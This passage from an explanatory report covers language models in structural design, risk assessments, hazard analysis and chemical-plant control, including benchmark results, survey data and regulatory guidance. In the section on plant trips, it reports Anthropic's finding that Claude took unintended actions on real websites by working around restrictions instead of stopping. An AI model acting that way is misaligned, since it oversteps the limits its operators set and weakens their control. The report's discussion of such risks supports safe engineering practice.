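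GPT-5.2's results in OpenSees are more worrying. About two-thirds of its scripts that ran were wrong and would have given an engineer a full set of forces for the wrong structure. In a frame whose three bays were three, two and four storeys high, it ran one beam from the leftmost column to the rightmost, over the shorter middle bay. Every Gemini 3 Pro script that ran was correct, so the two models differ even more in silent failures than in accuracy.

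In June 2026, Geng, Franklin and colleagues, in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, tested language models on ten irregular three-dimensional frames in SAP2000, with ten attempts at each frame. They counted an attempt as correct if every result they monitored was within 1% of the result from a model they had built by hand. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got none right. SAP2000 could import only 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts and 47% of Gemini's, and many of the scripts that did import had other errors, such as missing beams. The multi-agent system they tested got 90% right.

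This comparison favours the multi-agent system because its instructions included a template of SAP2000's syntax, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only the description of the building. Their scores of zero therefore partly reflect how well they knew SAP2000's file format. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. A model that can run its script, read the error message and try again would also probably fix many of the import failures.

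How Geng and colleagues divided the work among agents also strongly affected accuracy. One agent splits the building into floors, others list the nodes, beams, slabs and columns, and others add supports and loads. Two more write the script. When the researchers merged the two script-writing agents into one, accuracy on three of the buildings fell from between 80% and 90% to zero.

### The errors that remained

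In its failed attempts, the multi-agent system sometimes gave columns the properties of beams, left out loads or added loads that nobody had specified. Its automatic checks couldn't find these errors because they only test the geometry, for example whether two nodes are duplicates or a beam ends at a point that doesn't exist.

An engineer can find a missing load with one sum. The floors of Geng and colleagues' example building have a total area of 564 m² and carry 10 kN per square metre, so the supports must push up with a total of 5,640 kN. If the system omits the load on one 33 m² section of floor, the program will report 5,310 kN. Wrong column properties don't change the total, so the engineer also has to check the list of member sizes.

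Engineers also run a structure through two programs and compare the results. Similarly, *Toward Responsible AI in High-Stakes Domains* connected ChatGPT to OpenSees and compared the results with those from ETABS for four concrete frames. This is a good way to find a fault in a program or script, but it is weaker when both scripts have the same origin. The multi-agent system from April writes its OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS files from one shared description of the frame, so a load missing from that description would be missing from all three files, and the programs would still agree.

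For the same reason, accurate software can give false reassurance. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes design agents with a checking loop built around a calculation engine. The engine's errors were below 1% for simple beams and below 2–3% for continuous beams, trusses and frames. If someone entered the ends of the 6-metre beam as fixed, such an engine would accurately calculate 30 kNm, which is 33% too low for the real beam.

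### Reading codes and drawings

The frame tests gave the models a complete and tidy description of each structure, but a designer usually starts with drawings and hundreds of pages of building code, which are harder to use. *CivilCADBench* (November 2026) compares models' work on sets of civil engineering drawings with the designers' own files. It finds that leading models still fail on information that is in the original file but missing from a printed drawing.

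*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (October 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code, with questions in the style of a professional exam. The commercial models scored about 80–90% on multiple-choice questions. Fire safety experts rated the models' written answers only around 50–70% accurate, and most of those answers had major problems. Longer reasoning made no significant difference. The lower figures are closer to real use, because a designer who needs to know how wide an escape stair must be has no list of answers to choose from.

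*Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) describes two ways to get a compliance answer from a model. The model can search the code and answer from the passages it finds, or it can extract the building's details and send them to a program with fixed rules. The study's example is COMcheck, which checks compliance with American energy codes. With the second method, the model may still extract a wrong value, as with the calculation engine for building sites.

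### Who checks a design now

Structural design had several layers of checking long before chatbots. In the United States, a licensed engineer signs and seals the drawings and takes responsibility for them. Britain doesn't license structural engineers in this way, but its construction regulations require designers to have the skills, knowledge and experience for the job.

How much independent checking a design gets depends on how serious the consequences of failure would be. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, describe three levels of checking. At the lowest level, the designers check their own work. At the middle level, a colleague who didn't do the design checks it. At the highest level, which applies to structures such as grandstands and concert halls, a separate organisation checks it.

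Building control, the public or private body that checks compliance with building regulations, reviews plans and inspects the work at certain stages. An inspector may count the steel bars before concrete covers them. The count will show if the builder left bars out, but not if the designer specified too few, because the steel on site will match the drawing.

Some errors get past all of this. For 20 years, professionals in Britain have been able to report safety concerns confidentially to CROSS-UK (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), which publishes the lessons. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) includes two cases that involve ordinary design software. In a case from 2016, a building control officer repeatedly noticed the same calculation error, which was later traced to a flaw in the software. In 2017, drawings generated from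 a 3D model were missing several columns of an eight-storey building, and the error reached construction before anyone noticed.

None of the 20 cases involves AI, but they are only a selection of the reports, and many buildings designed with the help of a 2025 chatbot are probably still under construction. If one failed, the investigators might not find out where the wrong number came from, because a drawing of a beam looks the same whether a person or a chatbot calculated its size. A pattern could still appear first in the reports to CROSS, which can collect similar errors from firms that don't talk to one another.

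### What the engineering institutions advise

The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends that a senior engineer review any design an AI tool produces. It reminds firms that the law in many countries requires "competent persons" to carry out design, and asks whether a firm that leaves the work to AI meets that requirement. Staff should be able to report concerns, perhaps anonymously. The firm should be able to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects that may contain its errors.

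The Institution also suggests planning when to retire a tool. For example, software that designs to the first generation of Eurocodes may need replacing when the second generation takes effect. It advises against using some AI tools on hospitals, power stations, major bridges and similar projects, but its concern is security rather than the quality of AI's designs, since criminals could steal the layouts from a shared database.

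The Get It Right Initiative (GIRI), a British non-profit organisation that works to reduce construction errors, recommends four precautions in GIRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction* (2025):

- assess the risk of a task before using AI for it
- check the output with a separate system based on rules
- have the model show its reasoning step by step
- leave the final decision to a suitably qualified and experienced person

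For the 6-metre beam, visible reasoning would help if the model wrote "assuming fixed ends", because an engineer could check that against the drawing. It would help much less if the model wrote only *wL*²/12. A separate rule-based system would catch the mistake only if it took the support conditions from the drawing rather than from the model's output.

CIBSE, the professional body for engineers who design heating, ventilation, lighting and other building services, has also published a position statement on AI. Traviss (2026) reported it on 9 November in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*. CIBSE says the statement supports innovation while reinforcing professional accountability, human judgement and building safety.

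Surveyors have more specific duties. Their professional body, RICS, has had a standard on AI in force since 9 March 2026, as RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement* explains. It covers AI outputs that materially affect the surveyor's service. According to RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard*, firms must keep a written register to help manage the risks, train relevant staff at least once a year and state how human judgement will interact with the AI, for example through sample checks of its output. A similar register would help an engineering firm find every affected building after someone discovers a fault in a tool.

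### Whether the existing checks suit AI errors

The case for relying on existing checks is fairly strong. People also make design mistakes, and an independent checker who works from the drawings will get the correct 45 kNm whether the mistaken 30 came from a graduate engineer or a chatbot. A foreman using a homemade calculator doesn't have this protection. AI could also add to the checking, because a model can look at every beam in a building when a person has time for only some. GIRI estimates that avoidable errors cost British construction £10–25 billion a year, and it names poor planning and design as one of the areas where AI could reduce them most.

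The protection a second check gives depends on the checker being independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer's language model gets 2% of beams wrong and an independent checker misses one error in ten. Errors then remain in 0.2% of beams. If the checker instead asks the same model, and it repeats six mistakes out of ten, errors remain in 1.2% of beams, six times as many, even though two people have still signed the calculation.

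Checking a sample also works less well if the errors are scattered. The software flaw in the CROSS case produced the same mistake repeatedly, so a few calculations were enough to reveal it. A language model may get only one beam in 200 wrong, and a checker who recalculates ten at random has a 5% chance of picking that one. If the model can also produce a hundred pages of calculations in a few minutes, the checker may have to sample a smaller share.

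Relying on AI could also weaken engineers' skills over time. Engineers learn to distrust a figure like 30 kNm partly by calculating many beams themselves as graduates, and firms are most likely to hand that work to AI. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns of deskilling younger engineers and suggests keeping these tools from the most junior staff until they have shown that they understand the process. That makes sense, but a firm that does this pays for slower work now to have good checkers in fifteen years, and its competitors may not do the same.

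Existing checks probably work best for large and unusual structures, where a separate organisation repeats the important calculations. They are weaker for a house extension or a small shop, where an engineer who uses a chatbot to design a beam may also be the only person who checks it. Fewer people would be at risk if that beam failed, but there are many more such jobs.

A separate checker can stay independent with little extra effort by starting from the drawings and loads, using a different method or program, and looking at the designer's answer only at the end. An engineer working alone can at least do the one-minute balance check by hand before ordering the steel.

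## Risk assessments and work procedures written by AI

Risk assessments and work procedures contain little mathematics. Their most dangerous errors are missing hazards and missing steps, which are harder to spot than a wrong number. Someone has usually checked the calculation for a beam before builders put it up, but a language model's instructions for clearing a jammed machine may be posted on the factory wall unchecked.

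A risk assessment lists what could hurt people during a job, who might be hurt and how badly, and what the employer will do about it. A method statement turns those precautions into steps for the crew, so if the risk assessment omits a hazard, the method statement will probably contain no precaution against it.

A lockout procedure protects people who repair, clean or unjam machines. Main and Metelsky (2024), in *Views on the Current State of Controlling Hazardous Energy*, describe lockout/tagout as completely isolating hazardous energy, which is often the best protection against an unexpected start-up. The procedure lists every energy source, the switch or valve that cuts it off and where the padlock goes. It also explains how to release any stored energy and test that the machine is de-energized.

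### A lockout procedure with one energy source missing

Suppose a maintenance manager asks a chatbot for a lockout procedure for a machine that closes cardboard boxes. An electric motor drives the belt, and compressed air pushes a steel plate that folds the flaps down. The manager doesn't mention the air. The model writes:

1. Warn the operators and stop the machine.
2. Switch off the main electrical supply and padlock the switch.
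3. Press the start button to confirm that the machine is dead.
4. Clear the jam.

A mechanic follows every step. Nothing happens at step 3, because the start button has no power. But the air is still pushing on the plate, and only the jammed box is holding it back. When the mechanic pulls the box out, the plate comes down on their hand.

The procedure should also have told the mechanic to close and padlock the air valve and release the trapped pressure. Step 3 made the omission more dangerous because it tested only the electricity but led the mechanic to believe the whole machine was safe. A manager who reads the procedure at a desk may approve it because it includes a padlock and a test. A reviewer can find the omitted valve by taking the procedure to the machine and following the air hose.

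The safety office at Michigan Tech, a US university, warns in its slides that the most dangerous AI-written drafts are 80% correct but lack the precise controls that keep people alive. The 80% is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. The office adds that understaffed teams rely too much on good grammar and layout when they review such drafts.

In September 2026 WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, reported seeing similar errors in workplace documents written with AI. Some cited the laws of other provinces or American standards, and some omitted hazards specific to the workplace or procedures that the law requires, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026). WorkSafeNB allows employers to draft with AI but holds them responsible for the result. Its warning does not establish how common these errors are.

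### The British survey of AI in industry

A study by HSE, the British health and safety regulator, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), describes 247 uses of AI from 14 sectors. An anonymous online survey supplied 150 of them between August and November 2024, and HSE staff added others they knew about. A classification program then sorted the descriptions, with 87% accuracy on a sample of 100.

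| Kind of use | Share of the 247 uses | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Writing health and safety documents | 25.1% | Fairly evenly spread, with significant shares in chemicals and construction |
| Cameras that detect people, objects or missing protective equipment | 10.1% | Construction |
| Monitoring drivers | 9.3% | Logistics and transport (78% of these uses) |
| Inspection by drone | 6.1% | Quarries, offshore platforms and large construction projects |
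| Writing training material | 5.3% | – |

Logistics and transport, construction and manufacturing reported the most uses overall, and chemicals also featured prominently. Mining and quarrying barely appeared.

Writing safety documents was by far the largest group of uses, and generative AI, which includes language models, accounted for 61.5% of that group. Respondents used these tools for risk assessments, safety policies and operating procedures. Some also used them to help with hazard studies of industrial plants and with hazardous area classification, which identifies where an explosive atmosphere could form. A mistake in that classification could lead someone to install an ordinary electrical switch where flammable gas may be present.

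In one entry that Chambers and colleagues print in full, a company uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write safety documents with ">90% accuracy". The entry gives no method for measuring that accuracy, and its assurance field reads "N/A".

In a separate field for control measures in HSE's database, the company lists human oversight and a rule that it uses the model only for low-risk tasks. The respondent also wrote that managers rigorously analyse every document, but the company reports no audit or test that would show how many errors they catch. It plans to extend its use of AI to inspections and permits within three years. A permit to work authorises a dangerous job, such as entering a tank, so the low-risk rule may not last. HSE holds that employers must assess the risks of any AI use that affects workplace safety, which would include using AI to write the risk assessments.

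Other respondents reported more safeguards. Some require a person to approve safety-critical outputs, or keep a separate safety system that doesn't use AI. Others test the system before they deploy it, monitor its performance, audit it regularly or follow international standards on AI. Some bring in a third party, which in a few cases was another part of the same company. Several of these measures suit a robot or a camera better than a document. For example, an automatic shutdown can stop a forklift, but it doesn't help if a mechanic has already read a faulty procedure.

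The percentages don't show how common these uses are in British industry. HSE recruited people mainly through LinkedIn, and its invitation, *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024), asked for examples of AI that companies were trialling or using. Firms with no AI, or with a careless system, had little reason to respond. The researchers discarded 47 entries, including duplicates, wish lists and complaints about AI. They also counted uses, so a tool that one safety adviser tried once could count as much as one that serves 10,000 workers. Chambers and colleagues call the results indicative, not representative. The survey is good evidence that companies were already using language models for risk assessments in 2024, but it doesn't show how good the documents were.

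### What workers report

Tradesafe, a US company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed workers on some of these questions in September 2026. The 514 respondents worked in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026). Tradesafe published the results on 6 October, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since managers who worry about lockout procedures may buy more safety equipment.

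Of the 399 people who could see how their workplace produces safety documents, 51% said it uses generative AI to help write them. People in different roles gave sharply different answers about whether anyone independently reviews the AI's output before use.

| Role | Reported independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

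The last figure is the most worrying, because safety professionals are the people most likely to do this review. Leaders may be assuming that someone else has done it. The gap could also have less alarming causes. Safety professionals may have a stricter definition of "independent" than company directors. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) describes the other 77% as professionals who did not report a review, and some of them may not have known whether there was one. Safety professionals were also only one group among the 514, so the 23% could be based on few answers.

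In the same survey, 36% said they had come across a safety document written by AI that was out of date, too vague or incomplete. One in five had seen a bad outcome that they linked to such an error. Near misses were the most common, at 11%, followed by minor injuries (7%), failed inspections (6%), damage to property or equipment (5%) and serious injuries (3%).

If these are shares of the whole sample, about 15 people had seen a serious injury, though several may have seen the same accident, and they judged for themselves that an AI error had caused it. The 36% looks high, because it would be about 185 people, and only about 203 said that their workplace uses generative AI for these documents. Either nearly everyone who works with such documents has found a fault in one, or some people blamed AI for bad documents that a person wrote. The survey shows that workers believe AI errors are already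 hurting people, but accident investigators would have to confirm it.

Tradesafe also ran a small experiment. It showed each person a safety procedure containing a mistake and told them, at random, that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it with no review. When the mistake led to a serious injury, 56% blamed the company's leaders or safety department for the unreviewed AI draft, compared with 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft. A review therefore protects a company's reputation with its workers even if it misses the mistake. Only 18% of survey respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for such errors.

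### Comparing models with experienced engineers

Researchers can find hazards that a model leaves out by comparing its analysis with one by experienced engineers. Surveys can't reveal these hazards, because a worker may never learn that they were missing from the analysis.

The largest comparison so far comes from the car industry, where engineers list what could happen if a part fails and then rate the danger, much as a site manager does in a risk assessment. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such cases from real projects, all by certified safety engineers. Every case involves a car producing unintended drive force, but the road, weather, speed and traffic vary. In September 2026 they published results on 1,000 of the cases for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

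The models were very good at naming who was in danger, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.978 out of 1 for this. They were poor at describing how the accident would happen in the particular situation. The best score for that was 0.200, also out of 1, by GPT-5.5. The models typically identified the fault and the collision but left out a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, gave these scores, and its ratings agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

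Some of the low scores may be unfair. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the road was straight and left out the distance. The scenario printed in the paper includes the distance, so omitting it was a real error. But the scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks for leaving out a detail it never received. The scenario doesn't mention a straight road either, so the model seems to have invented that detail.

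The models did worse at grading the risk. The engineers rated how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the accident. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a grade from A to D, where D requires the strictest precautions, or into QM, which requires no special safety measures. GPT-5.5's grade matched the engineers' in 41.5% of cases. A program with a few simple rules, such as giving any accident with a pedestrian or cyclist the highest severity rating, did better than some of the models.

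One wrong rating can change the grade by two steps. In another example, a car is already slowing down from 40 km/h when someone crosses the road 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away at that speed. The engineers judged the accident fairly easy to avoid and gave the case a B. The model rated it very hard to avoid, which produced a D. That error would waste money on unnecessary precautions. The opposite error is more dangerous, and the models made it often. They gave QM to 14.9% of the cases the engineers had graded A, B or C.

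When Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first, that share rose to 41.0%. For grade C, the highest grade in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Most of the models still matched the engineers' grades more often overall, probably because they chose QM more often and QM is common in the data. A company that tested only overall accuracy could therefore pick the more dangerous way to use the model. Written reasoning may help a person check the answer, but it doesn't necessarily make the answer safer.

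In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a chemical plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, there were no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that models wrote were valid, so an engineer would have to read three to five of them, on average, to find a valid one.

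The safeguards the models suggested were also mostly procedural. For a tank that could overfill, a procedural safeguard might be an instruction to watch the level, while an engineered one might be a valve that closes by itself, even when the operator is tired or busy. A model that mostly suggests instructions can therefore produce a table that looks complete even though most of the protection depends on people.

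*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several earlier experiments with older models, which also gave mixed results. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of model responses in a hazard analysis. Charalampidou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 list control actions that could be unsafe, such as a command that comes too late, and experts had to correct about half of them. Collier and colleagues found that models were adequate at identifying hazards but struggled to rate risks with numbers. Wu and colleagues found something similar with much newer models.

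In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole assessments on their own and found weaknesses in both. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared models' safety analyses with those of experienced engineers and concluded that models show promise for documentation and passing on knowledge, but not as replacements for engineers.

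### Author or second source

Missing a hazard is more dangerous than inventing one. An engineer can cross out an invented hazard that a model adds to their list in about a minute, but if the model writes the list and leaves out compressed air, someone may lose a hand. A model that is wrong two times out of three can therefore still be worth consulting, provided the engineer has already written their own list.

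Having the AI write the first draft also affects how well the engineer thinks. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI draft tends to look for the kinds of hazards already in it, and spends most of the time checking those instead of looking for missing ones. An engineer who does think of a new hazard may doubt it because the AI didn't mention it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole job. Siddique claims that these effects multiply, since each one reduces what remains after the others.

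A simplified version of this theory with invented numbers shows how much the order could matter. Suppose a job has 20 hazards. An engineer working alone finds 80% of them and a model finds 50%, and the two miss hazards independently of each other. If they work separately and then combine their lists, they miss only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Now suppose the engineer starts from the model's list, and each of the four effects cuts the engineer's ability to find further hazards by a fifth. That leaves 0.8⁴ = 41% of it:

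share found = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.41 = 66%

| Who does the work | Share found | Hazards found out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50% | 10 |
| Engineer alone | 80% | 16 |
| Both separately, then a combined list | 90% | 18 |
| Engineer reviews the model's list | 66% | About 13 |

In the last row, the engineer and the model together find fewer hazards than the engineer alone. This result depends on the strength of the effects and the quality of the model. If the combined effects cut the engineer's ability by less than a quarter, reviewing the model's draft would find more hazards than working without it. If the model found 90% of the hazards, the reviewed list would contain 93%, although the engineer and the model would still find more by working separately, at 98%.

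Nobody seems to have measured these effects in hazard analysis. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60–70% of their effort checking the draft, but this is not an experimental result. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of work. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which those using AI did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Experiments on automation bias also support the general idea. But in the experiment that La Fata and colleagues cite, civil engineering students found more hazards with ChatGPT than without it.

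Letting a model write the first draft is easiest to justify where no expert would have written one. A small roofing firm may otherwise copy last year's risk assessment and change the address. A model that asks about the roof, the weather and the ladder could easily do better. Models are also good at turning legal language into plain words. In *Making Safety Communication Understandable*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, a safety manager describes having AI draft a plain-language radiation policy for a workforce that includes people who speak English as a second language, then checking the draft against South Carolina's regulations. Refusing to use AI has drawbacks too, and Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn against unwarranted rejection as well as over-reliance.

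Some tools are designed to make a model's draft easier to review. *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes one from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. The engineer describes the system, the tool turns the description into a list of requirements, and the engineer corrects the list before the tool proposes hazards. The engineer then removes duplicate and irrelevant hazards.

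Agreeing on the description first could have saved the mechanic's hand, because the engineer would have had a chance to add the air supply. But the model still proposes hazards before the engineer has made a list, so the engineer may search too narrowly. The tool also makes a first estimate of each hazard's severity and likelihood, but the results from Wu and colleagues suggest that engineers should make those ratings themselves.

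For most workplaces, it is better for the person who knows the job to write down the hazards first and then ask the model what is missing. Siddique lists this as one of four ways to divide the work, and it prevents the model's draft from narrowing what the person considers. The maintenance manager could walk around the box machine, note the electrical switch and ask the chatbot what other energy sources such machines have. Even a mediocre model would probably mention compressed air, though the manager would still need to go back and find the valve.

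### Whether people will keep the skill to check

All of this depends on someone who can make a good list without help. Respondents in the British survey worried that staff would lose safety-critical skills, and Chambers and colleagues think this risk is especially relevant to risk assessments. A firm might not notice the loss for years, because the documents would still look good.

HSE is now studying how AI changes this kind of thinking in a project called ThinkSHARP, which covers critical infrastructure and process industries such as chemicals. HSE (2026) invited engineering and safety professionals to complete an anonymous survey by 17 April and offered a follow-up interview. The firm Emlyn Square is running the survey, and the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is funding the project. The invitation describes the subject as AI's effect on "cognitive work" and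 decisions, which is broader than loss of skill. No results seem to have been published as of early December 2026.

A survey of this kind can show which tasks engineers have handed over to AI and whether they feel less confident, but not whether they have become worse at finding hazards, because people who have lost a skill may not realise it. In a direct test, engineers who use AI regularly and engineers who rarely use it would look for hazards in an unfamiliar plant without AI. Researchers would count the hazards each group missed and repeat the exercise a year later.

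## Control systems in chemical plants, power and water

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. In a chemical plant, OT keeps a reactor at the right temperature and pressure, and in a waterworks it adds the right amount of chlorine. A wrong command to a pump takes effect as soon as the pump receives it, whereas a faulty lockout procedure hurts someone only if a mechanic follows it. A serious failure can release toxic gas over a town or send unsafe water to thousands of homes.

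### From sensors to business networks

Engineers often describe these systems with the Purdue model, which sorts them into levels. The table simplifies the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
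|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers, which run the control programs | Small predictive models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Control room systems for one process | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems and data archives for the whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes |

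The AI at levels 0 to 3 is mostly predictive machine learning, such as a program that recognises a failing bearing from its vibration. According to the guidance, language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It may be days before anyone acts on an error in a business report, while a controller at level 1 may adjust a valve several times a second.

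### How a plant trips

A hazardous process normally has two separate systems. The ordinary control system makes small adjustments to keep the plant running. The protective system, called a safety instrumented system, acts only when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. It then trips the plant, forcing equipment into a safe state, for example by cutting off the heat and opening a vent.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. Its reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. In one fault scenario, the pressure gauge reads 1.2 bar too low. The ordinary controller receives a reading of 1.8 bar and closes the hydrogen vent to bring the reading back to 3.0, which would raise the true pressure to 4.2 bar.

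The protective system doesn't use that gauge. If it did, neither system would react to the rising pressure. When the true pressure reaches 4.0 bar, the protective system stops the heating and opens the vent and a second discharge valve. If the pressure still rises to 4.35 bar, the system also restricts the feed and stops the plant.

This separation can also limit the harm from a language model's mistakes, because the protective system trips at 4.0 bar whether a broken gauge or a bad command raised the pressure. But this works only if the model cannot change the limits or switch the protection off. Telling the model not to do so is not enough. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

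Protective systems can fail. If a vent has jammed nearly shut, a command to open it won't release much gas. A protective shutdown can also be dangerous, especially in power and water, where it may leave a hospital without electricity or a fire crew without water.

### The guidance from nine government bodies

CISA wrote its guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, and they published it on 3 December 2025. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain also contributed. The guidance is voluntary.

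CISA and its co-authors address language models most directly in a table of risks, where they write under "Reliability" that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads operators. They list unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts as possible results. They also warn that automated decisions may change over time and that tighter links between actions make it easier for one failure to cause others.

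The guidance recommends several controls. Suppose a waterworks wants a language model to analyse its chlorine readings:

- **Data leaves the plant network, and nothing comes back.** The plant sends copies of the readings to a separate system. The model has no standing connection into the plant, so neither the model nor someone who has hacked it can use that route to command the chlorine pump.
- **A person approves important actions.** A recommendation to change the dose goes through the same approval process as any other change. The guidance urges more caution with AI that acts on equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.
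- **The plant returns to conventional control if the AI performs badly.** The operators set thresholds in advance. If the model's output falls below them, ordinary automation or manual control takes over.
- **Testing moves towards the real plant in stages.** Engineers start with simple tests on separate equipment, then use more realistic systems that include real control hardware. Only then do they continue testing on the live plant.

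If data flows only from the control system to the model, the model can't send a bad command, but an operator may still follow its bad advice. For example, the model could misread the chlorine data and recommend half the required dose, and the operator might type that figure into the control system. Returning to manual control also works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and the guidance warns that reliance on AI can erode that skill. It suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

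The guidance gives a fictional power example in which AI predicts a company's generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets sensible targets, including 25% less downtime and few false alarms. But the only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure would be more dangerous, because a generator could break down while people are working near it.

NSA (2025) tells operators to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Conventional programs are already sufficient for many control tasks.

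### How reliable a protective function must be

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines the safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that has to act no more than about once a year, the SIL depends on the average probability that the function fails on demand, meaning when the plant needs it.

| SIL | Chance of failure per demand | Clean tests needed to show that the function reaches this level |
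|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column comes from a short calculation and is not a requirement of the standard. Suppose a function fails with probability *p* on each demand, and the demands are independent. The chance of *n* demands in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

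(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An engineer therefore needs about 3,000 demands without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one demand fails, the engineer needs about 4,700 in total.

Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires 3,000 demands without a failure. Waiting for real emergencies is also impractical, since a plant with one demand a year would take 3,000 years.

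For ordinary hardware, engineers avoid the wait by using failure records and regular tests. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks once in 100 years on average and someone tests it every year. Each time it sticks, about six months pass on average before the next test, so the valve is unavailable for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time, which is within the range for SIL 2. Failures of the sensor and the logic add to this figure.

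Software doesn't wear out as a valve does, so IEC 61508 relies on strict methods for specifying, writing and checking it. Those methods suit a short program with fixed rules, such as "stop the heating at 4.0 bar", but a language model has no such rules to check.

### Why a good test score isn't a SIL

Simulations can supply 3,000 demands quickly, but the result applies only to the system that the engineers tested. If the developer updates the model, the new version may behave differently in the cases that matter. Engineers can run the old test cases again, but the count of demands handled without failure starts at zero for the new version. A plant that uses a model over the internet may not learn about every update.

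The tests also have to resemble real emergencies. Suppose a model never fails on the kinds of fault in the test set, but one real emergency in ten is of another kind, and the model fails in 5% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, which is five times the limit for SIL 3, even if it passed all 3,000 tests. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each would not solve this, because repeated runs of the same scenario aren't independent samples of what can go wrong.

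A benchmark error rate differs from the chance of failure on demand. The error rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong in one particular set, and some of those wrong answers would be harmless in a plant. The chance of failure on demand covers everything from the sensor to the valve, including whether the response comes in time. A correct answer that comes too late to stop a reactor from bursting is a failure in the plant, although it would be marked correct on a benchmark.

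Standards for AI in this role are still at an early stage. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, divides AI into systems that existing safety standards can cover, systems that need extra measures, and systems that no known method can make compliant. A language model deciding whether to trip a reactor would probably belong to the last group. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* is a high-level introduction for senior managers. CISA and its co-authors note that current AI standards broadly suit ordinary business computing rather than industrial control.

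A language model kept out of the protective system can still make a plant more dangerous, because its mistakes in the ordinary control system can make the plant need protection more often. Suppose a protective function fails once in every 200 times it is needed, and the plant needs it once in ten years. A dangerous failure then happens once in 2,000 years on average. If the model's mistakes mean the plant needs protection once a year, the same protective function leaves a dangerous failure once in 200 years.

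### Language-model agents in a simulated acetone plant

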